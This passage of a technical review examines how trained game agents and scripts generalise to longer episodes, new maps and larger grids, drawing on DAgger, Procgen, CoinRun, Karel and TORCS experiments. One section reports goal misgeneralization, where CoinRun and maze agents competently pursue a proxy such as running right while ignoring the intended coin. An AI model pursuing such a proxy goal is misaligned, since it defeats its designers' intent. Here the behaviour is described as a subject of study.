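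Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The partly trained agent plays, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these examples to the data, retrains the agent on all of it and repeats. The agent's shortfall relative to the expert is then of order $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the agent's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$. If the mistake is irreversible, such as dropping the only key down a well, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the shortfall can grow with $T^2$, as it can without DAgger.

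Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a clone of a human driver kept falling off the track, and more demonstrations didn't help because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the agent no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, so the clone was a learned copy of a scripted agent. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of getting away from one it was already touching, and it often got stuck. The best DAgger agent travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

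More recent theory narrows the conditions for quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the network according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. They assume that the expert is deterministic and that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. With $n$ demonstrations, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at least once in an episode is of order $1/n$, whatever the episode's length. A departure can lose at most the whole episode's reward, so the expected loss of reward grows at most in proportion to $T$.

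This is consistent with the older bound. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error per step $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/T$, and $T^2\varepsilon$ then grows only like $T$. But this argument applies only when the demonstrations are as long as the test, so it doesn't cover a clone trained on 1,000-step play that has to continue for 5,000 steps. Foster and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled to the episode's length. The clone's shortfall didn't grow in longer episodes, but they trained and tested at the same length each time.

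If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the episode length in the worst case. The guarantee also weakens when the network can't represent the expert. This was probably true in the Mario experiment, because the planner had information that the clone lacked.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning practise on their own mistakes, which should protect them somewhat. But a trained agent's routine limits what it sees. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent can learn to rely on features that are informative only along its usual routes. One unlucky event can then push it into states it handles badly, even if it visited similar ones early in training.

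Errors can also compound inside an agent that learns a model of the game and uses its predictions. Pan reports that such agents degraded most in the longer Tape episodes, but the paper's table doesn't support this. DreamerV3, the agent of this type, lost about the same share of its successes as the others.

### Memory beyond its training length

An agent with no memory can fail in a longer episode only by reaching a game state it handles badly. The Amidar network had almost no memory, since it saw just four frames. Agents for games with hidden information need to remember more, and two designs for this are common.

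A recurrent network carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every step. If training episodes last 500 steps, the network has been trained only on the hidden states that arise within 500 steps. Over a longer run, the numbers may drift into ranges where the network's responses are untested. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) calls this the unexplored states hypothesis. Its evidence came from changing the initial hidden state when training language models. After 100 further training steps with initial states like those the models reach in use, they could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. A developer of game agents could try the same remedy by starting some training episodes with the hidden state left over from earlier play.

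Memory can also go wrong without a gradual drift. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten small games, each in a fully visible and a partly hidden version. In the fully visible version, only the current screen matters, but the agents' value estimates still depended on observations from throughout the episode. An unfamiliar observation could therefore contaminate the memory and disturb the agent's choices long afterwards. If the effect lasts, the share of runs with a contaminated memory grows as the episode goes on, even when unfamiliar observations arrive at a constant rate.

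A transformer, the other common design, uses stored records of earlier steps. If it keeps only the latest 100, it can't use the position of a door it last saw 200 steps ago. This limit applies in short episodes too, but longer ones leave more time for useful facts to drop out of the stored records. Keeping the whole history avoids this loss, but storage grows with every step and the history becomes longer than any the network handled in training.

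Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested such long runs in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*. In one of their tasks, Dark Key-to-Door, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, and does well if it remembers where they are. The researchers trained agents on 500-step tasks, froze them and ran them for 4,000 steps, counting successes in each 500-step window. Agents whose memories grew with the episode performed worse as the run went on. The researchers' own design kept up its performance and finished ahead of every alternative they tested. It stores up to 32 recent steps exactly and compresses everything older into a fixed-size summary, which it rewrites whenever the store is full.

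Replacing the summary at each update keeps its values within fixed limits, and was more stable than adding each update to the old summary, which lets the values grow. When the researchers gave an agent the summary from a different task, its behaviour shifted towards that task, so a wrong memory can do active harm. These results come from researchers testing their own method on small tasks without opponents, with three training runs per design.

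The type of memory that works best in short tasks may not work best in long ones. *Memory Gym* (2023) compared a GRU, a standard recurrent network, with Transformer-XL on three endless tasks, and the GRU was clearly more effective on all three. The agents trained on the endless versions, so the comparison gives little evidence of how agents perform in episodes longer than those they trained on.

### Reaching goals farther away than any in training

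A policy trained only on short tasks sometimes succeeds on long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies agents that must reach a given goal. By its definition, a policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs of start and goal within some distance $c$ makes it optimal for all pairs, however far apart.

This relies on a property they call planning invariance. Let $w$ be a waypoint on the best route from state $s$ to goal $g$. A planning-invariant policy chooses the same action whether its target is the goal or the waypoint:

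$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w)$$

Myers and colleagues prove that a policy that can reach every nearby goal can also reach distant ones, provided it minimises a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, under which a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose the policy can reach every goal within 10 metres. For a goal 20 metres away, it acts as it would for a waypoint halfway there, and the rest of the route is again within 10 metres. The same argument extends its range to 40 metres, then 80 and so on. The distance may differ by direction, since climbing down a cliff can be easier than climbing up. The proof requires success on nearby goals everywhere in the space, so the policy may fail if its route crosses even one untrained region.

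Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. The paper measures this with $\eta$, the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling. On a simple navigation task, $\eta$ was about 0.8 for CMD-1, a method built around the triangle inequality. At that rate, three doublings would leave about half the original success rate. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away and then had to reach more distant ones. Some methods generalised better than others, but none generalised perfectly.

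$\eta$ can fall below 1 even if the policy is no more likely to fail per metre when the goal is farther away. With a constant chance of failure per metre, doubling the distance squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81% ($\eta = 0.9$) and 50% becomes 25% ($\eta = 0.5$). These experiments also had no opponent and used one fixed goal at a time, whereas an agent may have to change goals during a match.

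### How scripts fail in long runs

A scripted route planner that searches a correct map has planning invariance because every section of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. Its hand-written rules also stay the same however long the episode runs. No script in the experiments above ran past the length its author had tuned it for, so it is still unknown how often scripts fail in long matches. But the ways they can fail follow from how they work.

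**Loops.** A script with no memory and no random choices will repeat the same sequence if it returns to an earlier state and the game and opponent are equally predictable. The Pac-Man tree can loop this way when a ghost stays near the last pills. Pac-Man approaches until the ghost is five squares away, retreats to six and approaches again. In a short test Pac-Man misses a few points, but in a long one it may stop scoring for the rest of the match. Learned agents can get stuck too, as the cloned Mario did.

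Loops also make a constant risk of getting stuck look like a gradual decline in play. If 1% of the runs still making progress enter a permanent loop every 100 steps, about 10% are stuck after 1,000 steps and 39% after 5,000. The average scoring rate across all runs falls steadily, even though the agents that aren't stuck play as well as before. Since a stuck agent may never die, a tester has to record when each run last made progress as well as when it ended.

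**Exhausted resources.** Suppose a script starts with 300 rounds of ammunition and fires once every five steps on average. It runs out around step 1,500, so a 1,000-step test won't show that it has no rule for fighting without ammunition. Its chance of failing at each step stays flat until the ammunition runs out, then jumps. Food can run out in the same way, and agents in the dungeon game NetHack are known to starve to death.

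**Stale maps.** Some scripts record walls, items or enemy positions to plan around things that are now out of view. If each record has a 0.001 chance per step of becoming false, about 63% of the records are wrong after 1,000 steps without being updated. The planner may then keep sending its character towards a bridge that an opponent has destroyed. A script that reads the true state from the game's variables avoids this problem.

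A programmer can add rules that make a script detect a lack of progress, hold some ammunition in reserve or discard old records after a set time. The most useful rules come from watching the script's own long runs, because these contain situations its author didn't foresee. This is much like DAgger, with the programmer supplying the corrections by hand.

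## Unseen maps and terrain

A new map puts an agent in unfamiliar positions from the first step, whereas a long match can lead it there gradually. The difficulty depends on how much the map differs from the training maps. A new map from the same generator rearranges familiar pieces. A larger map has longer routes and more ground to search. A map may also contain a new kind of terrain, such as ice, where the same move has a different result.

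### How a network memorises a map

A network that plays one map well may have tied its moves to fixed coordinates. Its input has a separate number for every pixel or square, so training can link "go left" to a spot on the screen regardless of what is there. The network may also have learned to rely on landmarks. If a red crate always stood beside the correct turning in training, "turn at the red crate" earned as much reward as "turn towards the exit", but the crate rule fails on a map where the crate stands in a dead end.

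In a game without randomness, the agent hardly needs the screen. The same moves from the same start always have the same result, so a list of moves that reached the exit once will reach it every time. A network with a clock or a memory can learn such a list directly, and one that receives only the current screen can do much the same by memorizing which move to make at each familiar screen.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 small video games with computer-generated levels. In one experiment, they trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels for each game. Each episode began on the first level, moved to the next whenever the agent completed one, and ended when the agent failed. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled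 the levels, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Witty and colleagues found signs of the same problem inside their Amidar network. They compared the last layer's activity on altered boards with its activity in training. The agent scored worst where the activity was farthest from anything in training, and it always overestimated how much reward it would collect from unfamiliar positions. The agent also did slightly worse on altered boards when it was trained until its score stopped rising than when training ended earlier.

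### Scripts with a pathfinder

A script can avoid memorising the layout by calling a pathfinder, a routine that takes a map and two positions and returns a route. A simple one marks every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back. The layout is an input to this routine, so a maze the programmer has never seen is no harder than a familiar one of the same size. But the script needs access to the map, which an agent playing from pixels doesn't have.

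The rest of the script may be less flexible. The weaknesses below follow from how programmers write scripts, not from an experiment.

A guard's script might hard-code a patrol between squares (12, 4) and (12, 20). If (12, 4) is inside a rock on a new map, the pathfinder finds no route. Unless the programmer wrote a rule for that case, the guard stands still, much as the Amidar agent did.

A script for a strategy game might place its six defenders at a chokepoint, the narrowest gap between its base and the enemy's. This works on maps with one narrow pass. On a map with two passes, the enemy can use the other one, and on an open plain the narrowest gap may be 40 squares wide.

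Pathfinders often use a table of movement costs, with perhaps 1 for grass and 3 for swamp. A new map may include terrain that the table doesn't list, such as ice. If the script treats unlisted terrain as blocked, it ignores a frozen river that would make a good shortcut. If it treats ice as grass, it may send a character sliding into the water. In both cases the pathfinder still finds the shortest route according to the values it uses, but its value for ice is wrong.

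### CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun is a platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle or a monster, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can create as many levels as they like and keep some for testing.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how many training levels an agent needs to solve new ones. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, then tested it without further training on new levels from the same generator. They used two networks, a small three-layer one from earlier Atari research and a deeper one called IMPALA, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives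 the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had trained on but failed a third of the new ones. Training on more levels narrowed this gap, and the deeper network needed fewer levels to do well on new ones. After training on 2,000 levels, it solved 90.9% of new levels, while the small network solved 87.6% after training on 16,000. The deeper network's solve rate still fell more between training levels and new ones, by 6.9 points compared with 1.7.

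Standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network or covering parts of the image during training, also narrowed the gap. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these, which makes sense if part of the problem is that agents memorise sequences of actions. But Cobbe and colleagues cite maze experiments by other researchers in which similar methods often failed to prevent memorisation.

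Agents needed far more training levels to generalize to new mazes than to new CoinRun levels. In this second game, the agent had to find the exit of a maze while seeing only the 9 × 9 patch of squares around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, a version of the deeper network with a memory solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones. It took 64,000 training mazes to bring the gap below one percentage point. In a third game, with coins scattered over larger levels, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

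Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of training. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers attribute this to the range of difficulties in a large set, which lets the agent learn skills on easy levels that help it with hard ones.

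A new level from the generator that made the training levels is a fairly mild test. According to Cobbe and colleagues, *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators had made their training levels.

### Held-out levels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen's training and test split. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests them on an unlimited set of others. But the main Procgen results in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) come from the 200 levels on which its agents trained, so they don't show how those agents play new maps.

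*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls Maze and Heist the most challenging Procgen games for generalisation. In Maze the agent looks for a piece of cheese, and in Heist it collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem. The paper reports that until one recent method, agents did only slightly better than a random walk in these games.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play on the same held-out levels. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels in each of eight games, for 8 million steps. He then tested each agent in two ways, because a PPO policy assigns a probability to every action. The tester can draw an action at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most probable one. These are the average scores in five of the games:

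| Game | Random play, new levels | Sampled actions, new levels | Most probable action, new levels | Drop from training levels, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

The drops in Miner and Heist are almost equal, but the Miner agents still scored five times as much as random play, while the Heist agents did no better than random. The CoinRun agents' scores hardly dropped, but only because the agents solved just 57% or so of the levels in either set.

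The Heist result was more striking after longer training. Agents trained for 25 million steps, in a set-up that also ran more copies of the game in parallel, scored 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on new ones. Random play scored 3.15 on the new levels, so the agents had kept none of their advantage over chance, even though they retained 43% of their training score.

The choice between sampled and most probable actions can matter as much as the new map. In Miner, the same network did far better than random play when it sampled its actions and worse than random play when it always took the most probable one. Keshari suggests that an agent without sampling may repeat a failing route forever, while an occasional random move gets it out, but he didn't isolate this cause. He also checked the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven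 sampled the actions of agents like these, nine of them without an explicit setting.

These results come from one independent researcher who trained the agents with little compute and few runs per game, so stronger methods may well do better. Heist was already difficult in 2019, though. Keshari reads the held-out score in the original Procgen results as about 2 on easy levels, which is also close to chance.

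### Competent play towards the wrong goal

An agent can also play a new level skilfully but fail because it pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the ordinary version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents avoided obstacles as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

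In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the agent had no way to learn which one its designers meant. Adding more levels with the coin at the right-hand end wouldn't have helped, but varying the coin's position did. Agents did much better when even 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training, and its agent could then find coins anywhere.

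A little variety in where the goal appeared during training did not stop a maze agent from relying on its location. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within increasingly large regions around the corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often not in the corner itself.

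The score alone can fail to show that an agent has learned the wrong goal. On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned only to run right both get full marks, however many new levels they are tested on. The second agent's score falls when the coin is moved, but the score doesn't show why. Two agents could each collect the coin on 40% of the altered levels, with one dying on most of the remaining levels and the other reaching the far end safely without the coin. The first would need practice with obstacles, while the second would need training levels with the coin in other places.

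An agent can also pick up the coin by accident if the coin lies in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible, and used that as a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later test in which a standard agent scored 3.63% above its baseline while running straight past the coin. The paper suggests that the agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which gave it more chances to touch the coin by luck. A tester can expose the problem by recording three outcomes separately: the agent got the coin, it reached the end without it, or it died or got stuck.

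A programmer can make the same mistake in a script. "Run right and jump over obstacles" is shorter than a rule that locates the coin, and it works on every ordinary level. Anyone who reads the script can see that it contains no rule for the coin, but they can't spot the same omission by reading the network's weights.

### How the input format decides which changes hurt

The same change to a map can be trivial or serious depending on how the agent receives the map. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a puzzle on a 6 × 6 board. The agent has to move nine pieces, each with a shape and a colour, into four buckets in the corners. A hidden rule decides which moves the game accepts. For example, each colour might have to go into its own bucket, or the player might have to clear the board in reading order. The only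 feedback the agent gets is whether each move was right.

The network received the board in two formats. The spatial format is a stack of eight grids, one for each shape and colour, with a 1 wherever a piece has that property. The object format lists each piece's shape, colour, row and column.

The spatial agents trained with pieces only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern and were then tested with pieces on any square. Error rates were typically 25–35% with pieces only on white squares. With pieces on any square, most rose to 55–75%, and they exceeded 80% for several rules that depend on position, such as reading order.

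The format may explain this, because the inputs for the black squares were always 0 during training. A weight that multiplies 0 doesn't affect the output, so training leaves it close to its random starting value. When a piece appears on a black square, it enters the network through those untrained weights. The outputs for moves on black squares are also untrained, because this format has a separate output for each combination of square and bucket.

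The researchers raised the number of pieces from 9 to 16 for the object agents. Errors rose for most rules. The increase was fairly small when the rule matched a colour or shape to a bucket, since the agent can judge each piece on its own. It was often much larger for rules about order, where every extra piece is one more to compare.

Mathew and colleagues tested each format only on the change most likely to cause it problems, so the study doesn't show which format is more robust. They didn't test an object agent on the checkerboard, but it might have done better there, because its format gives rows and columns as separate inputs and the white squares alone include every row and column.

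### Larger maps

A larger map is harder for almost any agent. Doubling the sides of a square map roughly doubles route lengths and quadruples the area to search. If the time limit stays at 500 steps, an agent that needed 300 on the smaller map may run out of time even with perfect play. The limit should grow with the map, or the tester should count timeouts separately from other failures. A scripted pathfinder also has to examine up to four times as many squares, which matters if the game limits the time per move.

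The input format also affects how well an agent handles larger maps. If the game shrinks the whole map into an image of fixed size, corridors on a larger map appear thinner than any the agent saw in training. A view centred on the character keeps the scale constant, so each screen looks familiar on a map of any size. But the agent then sees only part of the map at once and has to remember more.

In tests by Myers and colleagues, one method lost about a fifth of its success rate each time the distance to the goal doubled, but the map stayed the same size. Researchers have tested larger grids directly in Karel, a grid world where they have compared short programs with networks.

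CoinRun's difficulty setting affects the number of sections in a level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 levels and moved them to harder ones outside that set. These agents learn a model of the game that can redraw the screen. The paper's own method redrew enemies that had newly appeared, but the methods it was compared with did not. An agent can't plan around an enemy that its model leaves out, whatever the level's size.

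### New kinds of terrain

An agent may recognise everything on a map with a new kind of terrain and still be wrong about what will happen. Langosco and colleagues created such a case by making the wall at the end of CoinRun levels permeable. In training, this wall had always been solid, with the coin beside it. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and each time walked through it and kept going right.

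The network's value estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, so an agent that followed them would have stopped there. But the part of the network that chose the moves had learned a simpler rule of always moving right.

This experiment recorded behaviour rather than a change in score, and the same behaviour could be good or bad. The agent would seem to have adapted well to the new terrain if there were a coin behind the wall, but it would have died if there were a pit. A script whose pathfinder treats every wall as solid would never reach the coin or the pit.

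Once a script's author knows about the new terrain, changing one entry in the script's cost table may be enough to handle it. If the terrain first appears in the middle of a match, the script can still work if it has a rule to correct its map and plan again whenever a move doesn't end where expected.

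## Programs and networks compared on new tracks and larger grids

A hand-written script and a trained network differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one performs better on a new map. Programmatic policies allow a closer comparison. A researcher designs a small programming language, and an algorithm searches for the program in that language that plays best, so both the program and the network come from an automatic process applied to the same game.

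Between 2018 and 2021, several groups reported that programs handled new race tracks, larger grids and tighter parking spaces far better than neural networks did. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues re-examined these experiments in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) and concluded that much of the difference came from the inputs and rewards the networks had received in training.

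### A program for the accelerator

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for programs that can drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. On each step the agent reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and the accelerator. The method first trains a network with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and then searches for a program that copies the network. As in DAgger, each round of search adds examples from the current program's own driving, labeled with the network's actions. Without these added examples, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race.

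The search also needed human guidance. The programs could only switch between PID controllers, which are standard feedback rules for holding a measurement near a target. Without that restriction, the search again found no program that could finish. The program run on a new track therefore combines an engineer's idea of how to control a car with what the search discovered.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, improved the method and printed one of the accelerator programs it found. Written out with the controller formula of the 2018 paper, it reads:

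```
if -0.011 < position < 0.011:
    target = 0.45
else:
    target = 0.39
accelerator =  3.54 * (target - revs)
            +  0.03 * (sum of target - revs over the last five readings)
            + 53.39 * (previous revs - revs)
```

"Position" is how far the car is from the centre line, and "revs" is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car is on the centre line and its revs have stayed at 0.40 for five readings, the target is 0.45. The first term is then 3.54 × 0.05, or 0.177, the second is 0.0075 and the third is 0, so the program sets the accelerator to their sum, about 0.18. If the car is off the centre line instead, the target falls to 0.39, the sum is about −0.04, and the car gets no throttle. The third term reacts to sudden changes. If the revs jump from 0.40 to 0.41 while the car is on the centre line, this term is −0.53, which outweighs the other two and cuts the throttle.

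The program uses two of the 29 sensors. It aims for the same modest engine speed on a long straight and before a hairpin, so the search could not tune it to floor the accelerator on one particular straight.

### The first results

On the training tracks, the 2018 networks were faster than the programs, averaging 54 seconds a lap against 62 on the easier track and 110 against 159 on the harder one, Aalborg. Verma and colleagues then ran each agent on two new tracks about as difficult as the one it was trained on. The programs finished on all four new tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. On one of these, Ruudskogen, the networks crashed after an average of 3,232 metres of a 3,274-metre lap. A test that records only "finished" or "crashed" would score this the same as a crash at the first corner.

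The programs also handled missing sensor readings better. When the revs and position sensors each went blank half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and the program after 1,976 metres, even though the program's accelerator rule depends on those sensors. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat this test.

The 2019 study trained each agent on one of five tracks, with 25 runs per track, and tested it on the other four, giving 20 pairs of training and test tracks. In the median run, the programs finished on 10 of the 20 pairs and the networks on 2. But for two of the training tracks, most of the networks couldn't finish a lap even on the track they had trained on, so their eight failures on other tracks don't show that the new tracks were the problem. Without those eight pairs, the programs finished on 5 of 12 and the networks on 2. In both cases where the networks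 finished, they were faster than the programs, by 10 seconds a lap in one and 110 in the other.

Verma and colleagues also give results for a simple hand-written PID controller, which they used as a starting point for the search. This controller, the only scripted agent in these racing experiments, never crashed on any of the five tracks, while the networks crashed in 24% of runs on the easiest and 92% on the hardest. But its lap times imply an average speed of only about 10 metres per second on every track, compared with about 40 for the median network on the easiest track.

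Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reported that programs found on small grids still worked on a 100 × 100 grid, where networks failed. Inala and colleagues (2020) reported that programs could get a car out of tighter parking spaces than any in their training.

### Less reward for speed

The hand-written controller suggests one reason why programs might transfer well, which is that they drive slowly. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this idea by changing the reward for the networks. It has the form

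$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's forward speed, $\theta$ is the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ is the distance from the centre line. The earlier studies used $\beta = 1$, and the re-test used $\beta = 0.5$.

Halving $\beta$ can change whether driving faster raises or lowers the reward, because every term is multiplied by the speed $V$. For a car moving forwards, the reward is $V(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|)$. Suppose the car points straight along the track but is 0.6 of the way from the centre to the edge, and $d$ is 1 at the edge, as it is for the TORCS position sensor. With $\beta = 1$ the bracket equals 0.4, so driving faster raises the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$ it equals −0.1, so driving faster lowers the reward, which favours slowing down until the car is back near the centre.

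The re-test gives these lap times. (The training track in the first row is the one that the 2018 paper calls CG-Speedway-1.)

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Share of β = 0.5 networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 runs |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
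| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 runs |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 100% of the 4 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 100% of the 4 |

The cautious networks gave up speed on their training tracks, but most of those that had learned to drive there could then drive on other tracks. On Ruudskogen they were 33 seconds a lap faster than the program. A neural network can evidently handle a new track.

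These percentages leave out every run that failed to learn its training track. Counting all the runs, 10 of 30 networks could drive G-Track-2, 9 of 30 could drive E-Road and 4 of 15 could drive the last two tracks. The higher figures are useful to a developer who can discard the failed runs, which can be spotted without a new track, but they overstate how reliably the training method produces a driver. Four successes out of four is also a small sample. If each network had a 50% chance of finishing, all four would still finish about 6% of the time.

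The programs share the networks' weakness, because the 2018 method copies a network and can't improve much on a bad one. All three of its runs in the table succeeded, but when Verma and colleagues ran it 25 times per track in 2019, its programs crashed exactly as often as the networks on each of the five training tracks.

The re-test also didn't isolate the effect of $\beta$. Rajabpour and colleagues trained only the cautious networks and took the $\beta = 1$ results, which had three runs per track, from the 2018 paper. Any other difference between the two training set-ups could have contributed to the results. They also chose the cautious reward knowing that faster networks had crashed on these same four tracks, so the training design wasn't entirely independent of the test tracks.

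Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs generalise partly because the search is bad at maximising the reward, and that programs as fast as the networks would crash on new tracks too. Besides the PID programs, the 2019 study produced decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees were faster than the PID programs in training and did worse on new tracks, which fits this explanation. But the trees' median lap on G-Track was 78 seconds, about the same as the networks' 79, and according to Verma and colleagues the trees still generalised better than the networks overall. So speed probably explains only part of the gap in generalisation.

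### A smaller view of a larger grid

Karel is a programming language for teaching beginners. Its programs control an agent that moves around a grid, picks up and puts down markers, and can detect markers and obstacles (*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, 2026). Trivedi and colleagues' system, LEAPS, first learns to represent Karel programs as points in a space where programs with similar behaviour lie close together. It then searches that space for one that scores highly.

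The programs and the main network in that comparison had very different inputs. A Karel program can check only whether the squares in front, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether there is a marker where the agent stands. The main network was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and it received the whole grid. Trivedi and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, an LSTM, that received only the local view available to the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues added a plain network with no recurrent memory that received the local view and the last action it had taken.

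Each cell in the table below shows the average score on the training grids (8 × 8 or 12 × 12), followed by the score on 100 × 100 grids.

| Agent | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| Convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
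| LSTM, local view | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| Plain network, local view and last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The plain network matched or beat the programs on every task at both grid sizes. It did so in 30 training runs, and four other training settings also gave perfect scores on four of the five tasks at the large size, so the result is probably not luck.

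The last action matters because the local view is often ambiguous. For example, an agent escaping from a maze by following the wall on its right might walk north up a corridor, find an opening to the east and turn right to face it. The corridor it came from is now on its right, so its right is still clear. If the agent knew only that, it would turn right again and walk back the way it came. If it also knows that it has just turned right, it can step forward instead.

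The local view contains four yes-or-no facts, which makes 16 combinations, and there are five possible last actions. Apart from the first step, when there is no last action, the network can therefore receive only 80 different inputs. These are the same on a grid of any size, so the network is little more than a table with 80 rows. The convolutional network, by contrast, receives very different inputs on a grid with 10,000 squares than on one with 64.

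Rajabpour and colleagues made the network generalise by removing the part of the input that changes with the size of the grid, which required someone to know that the rest would be enough. The designers of the Karel language had made the same decision for the programs. The experiment therefore shows that the input caused much of the original gap between programs and networks, but it gives no reason to expect that a network that sees the whole map will generalise to a bigger one.

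The LSTM had the local view and still fell from 1.00 to 0.04 in the maze, possibly because a larger grid also means a longer episode. In the re-test, the limit for the maze rose from 100 steps in training to 100,000 in the test. If Trivedi and colleagues also allowed much longer runs, the LSTM's hidden state had far more time to drift than in training, whereas a memory that holds only one action can't drift. Nobody tested this explanation. With such a high limit, an agent could also score 1.00 even if it took a very long time to get out.

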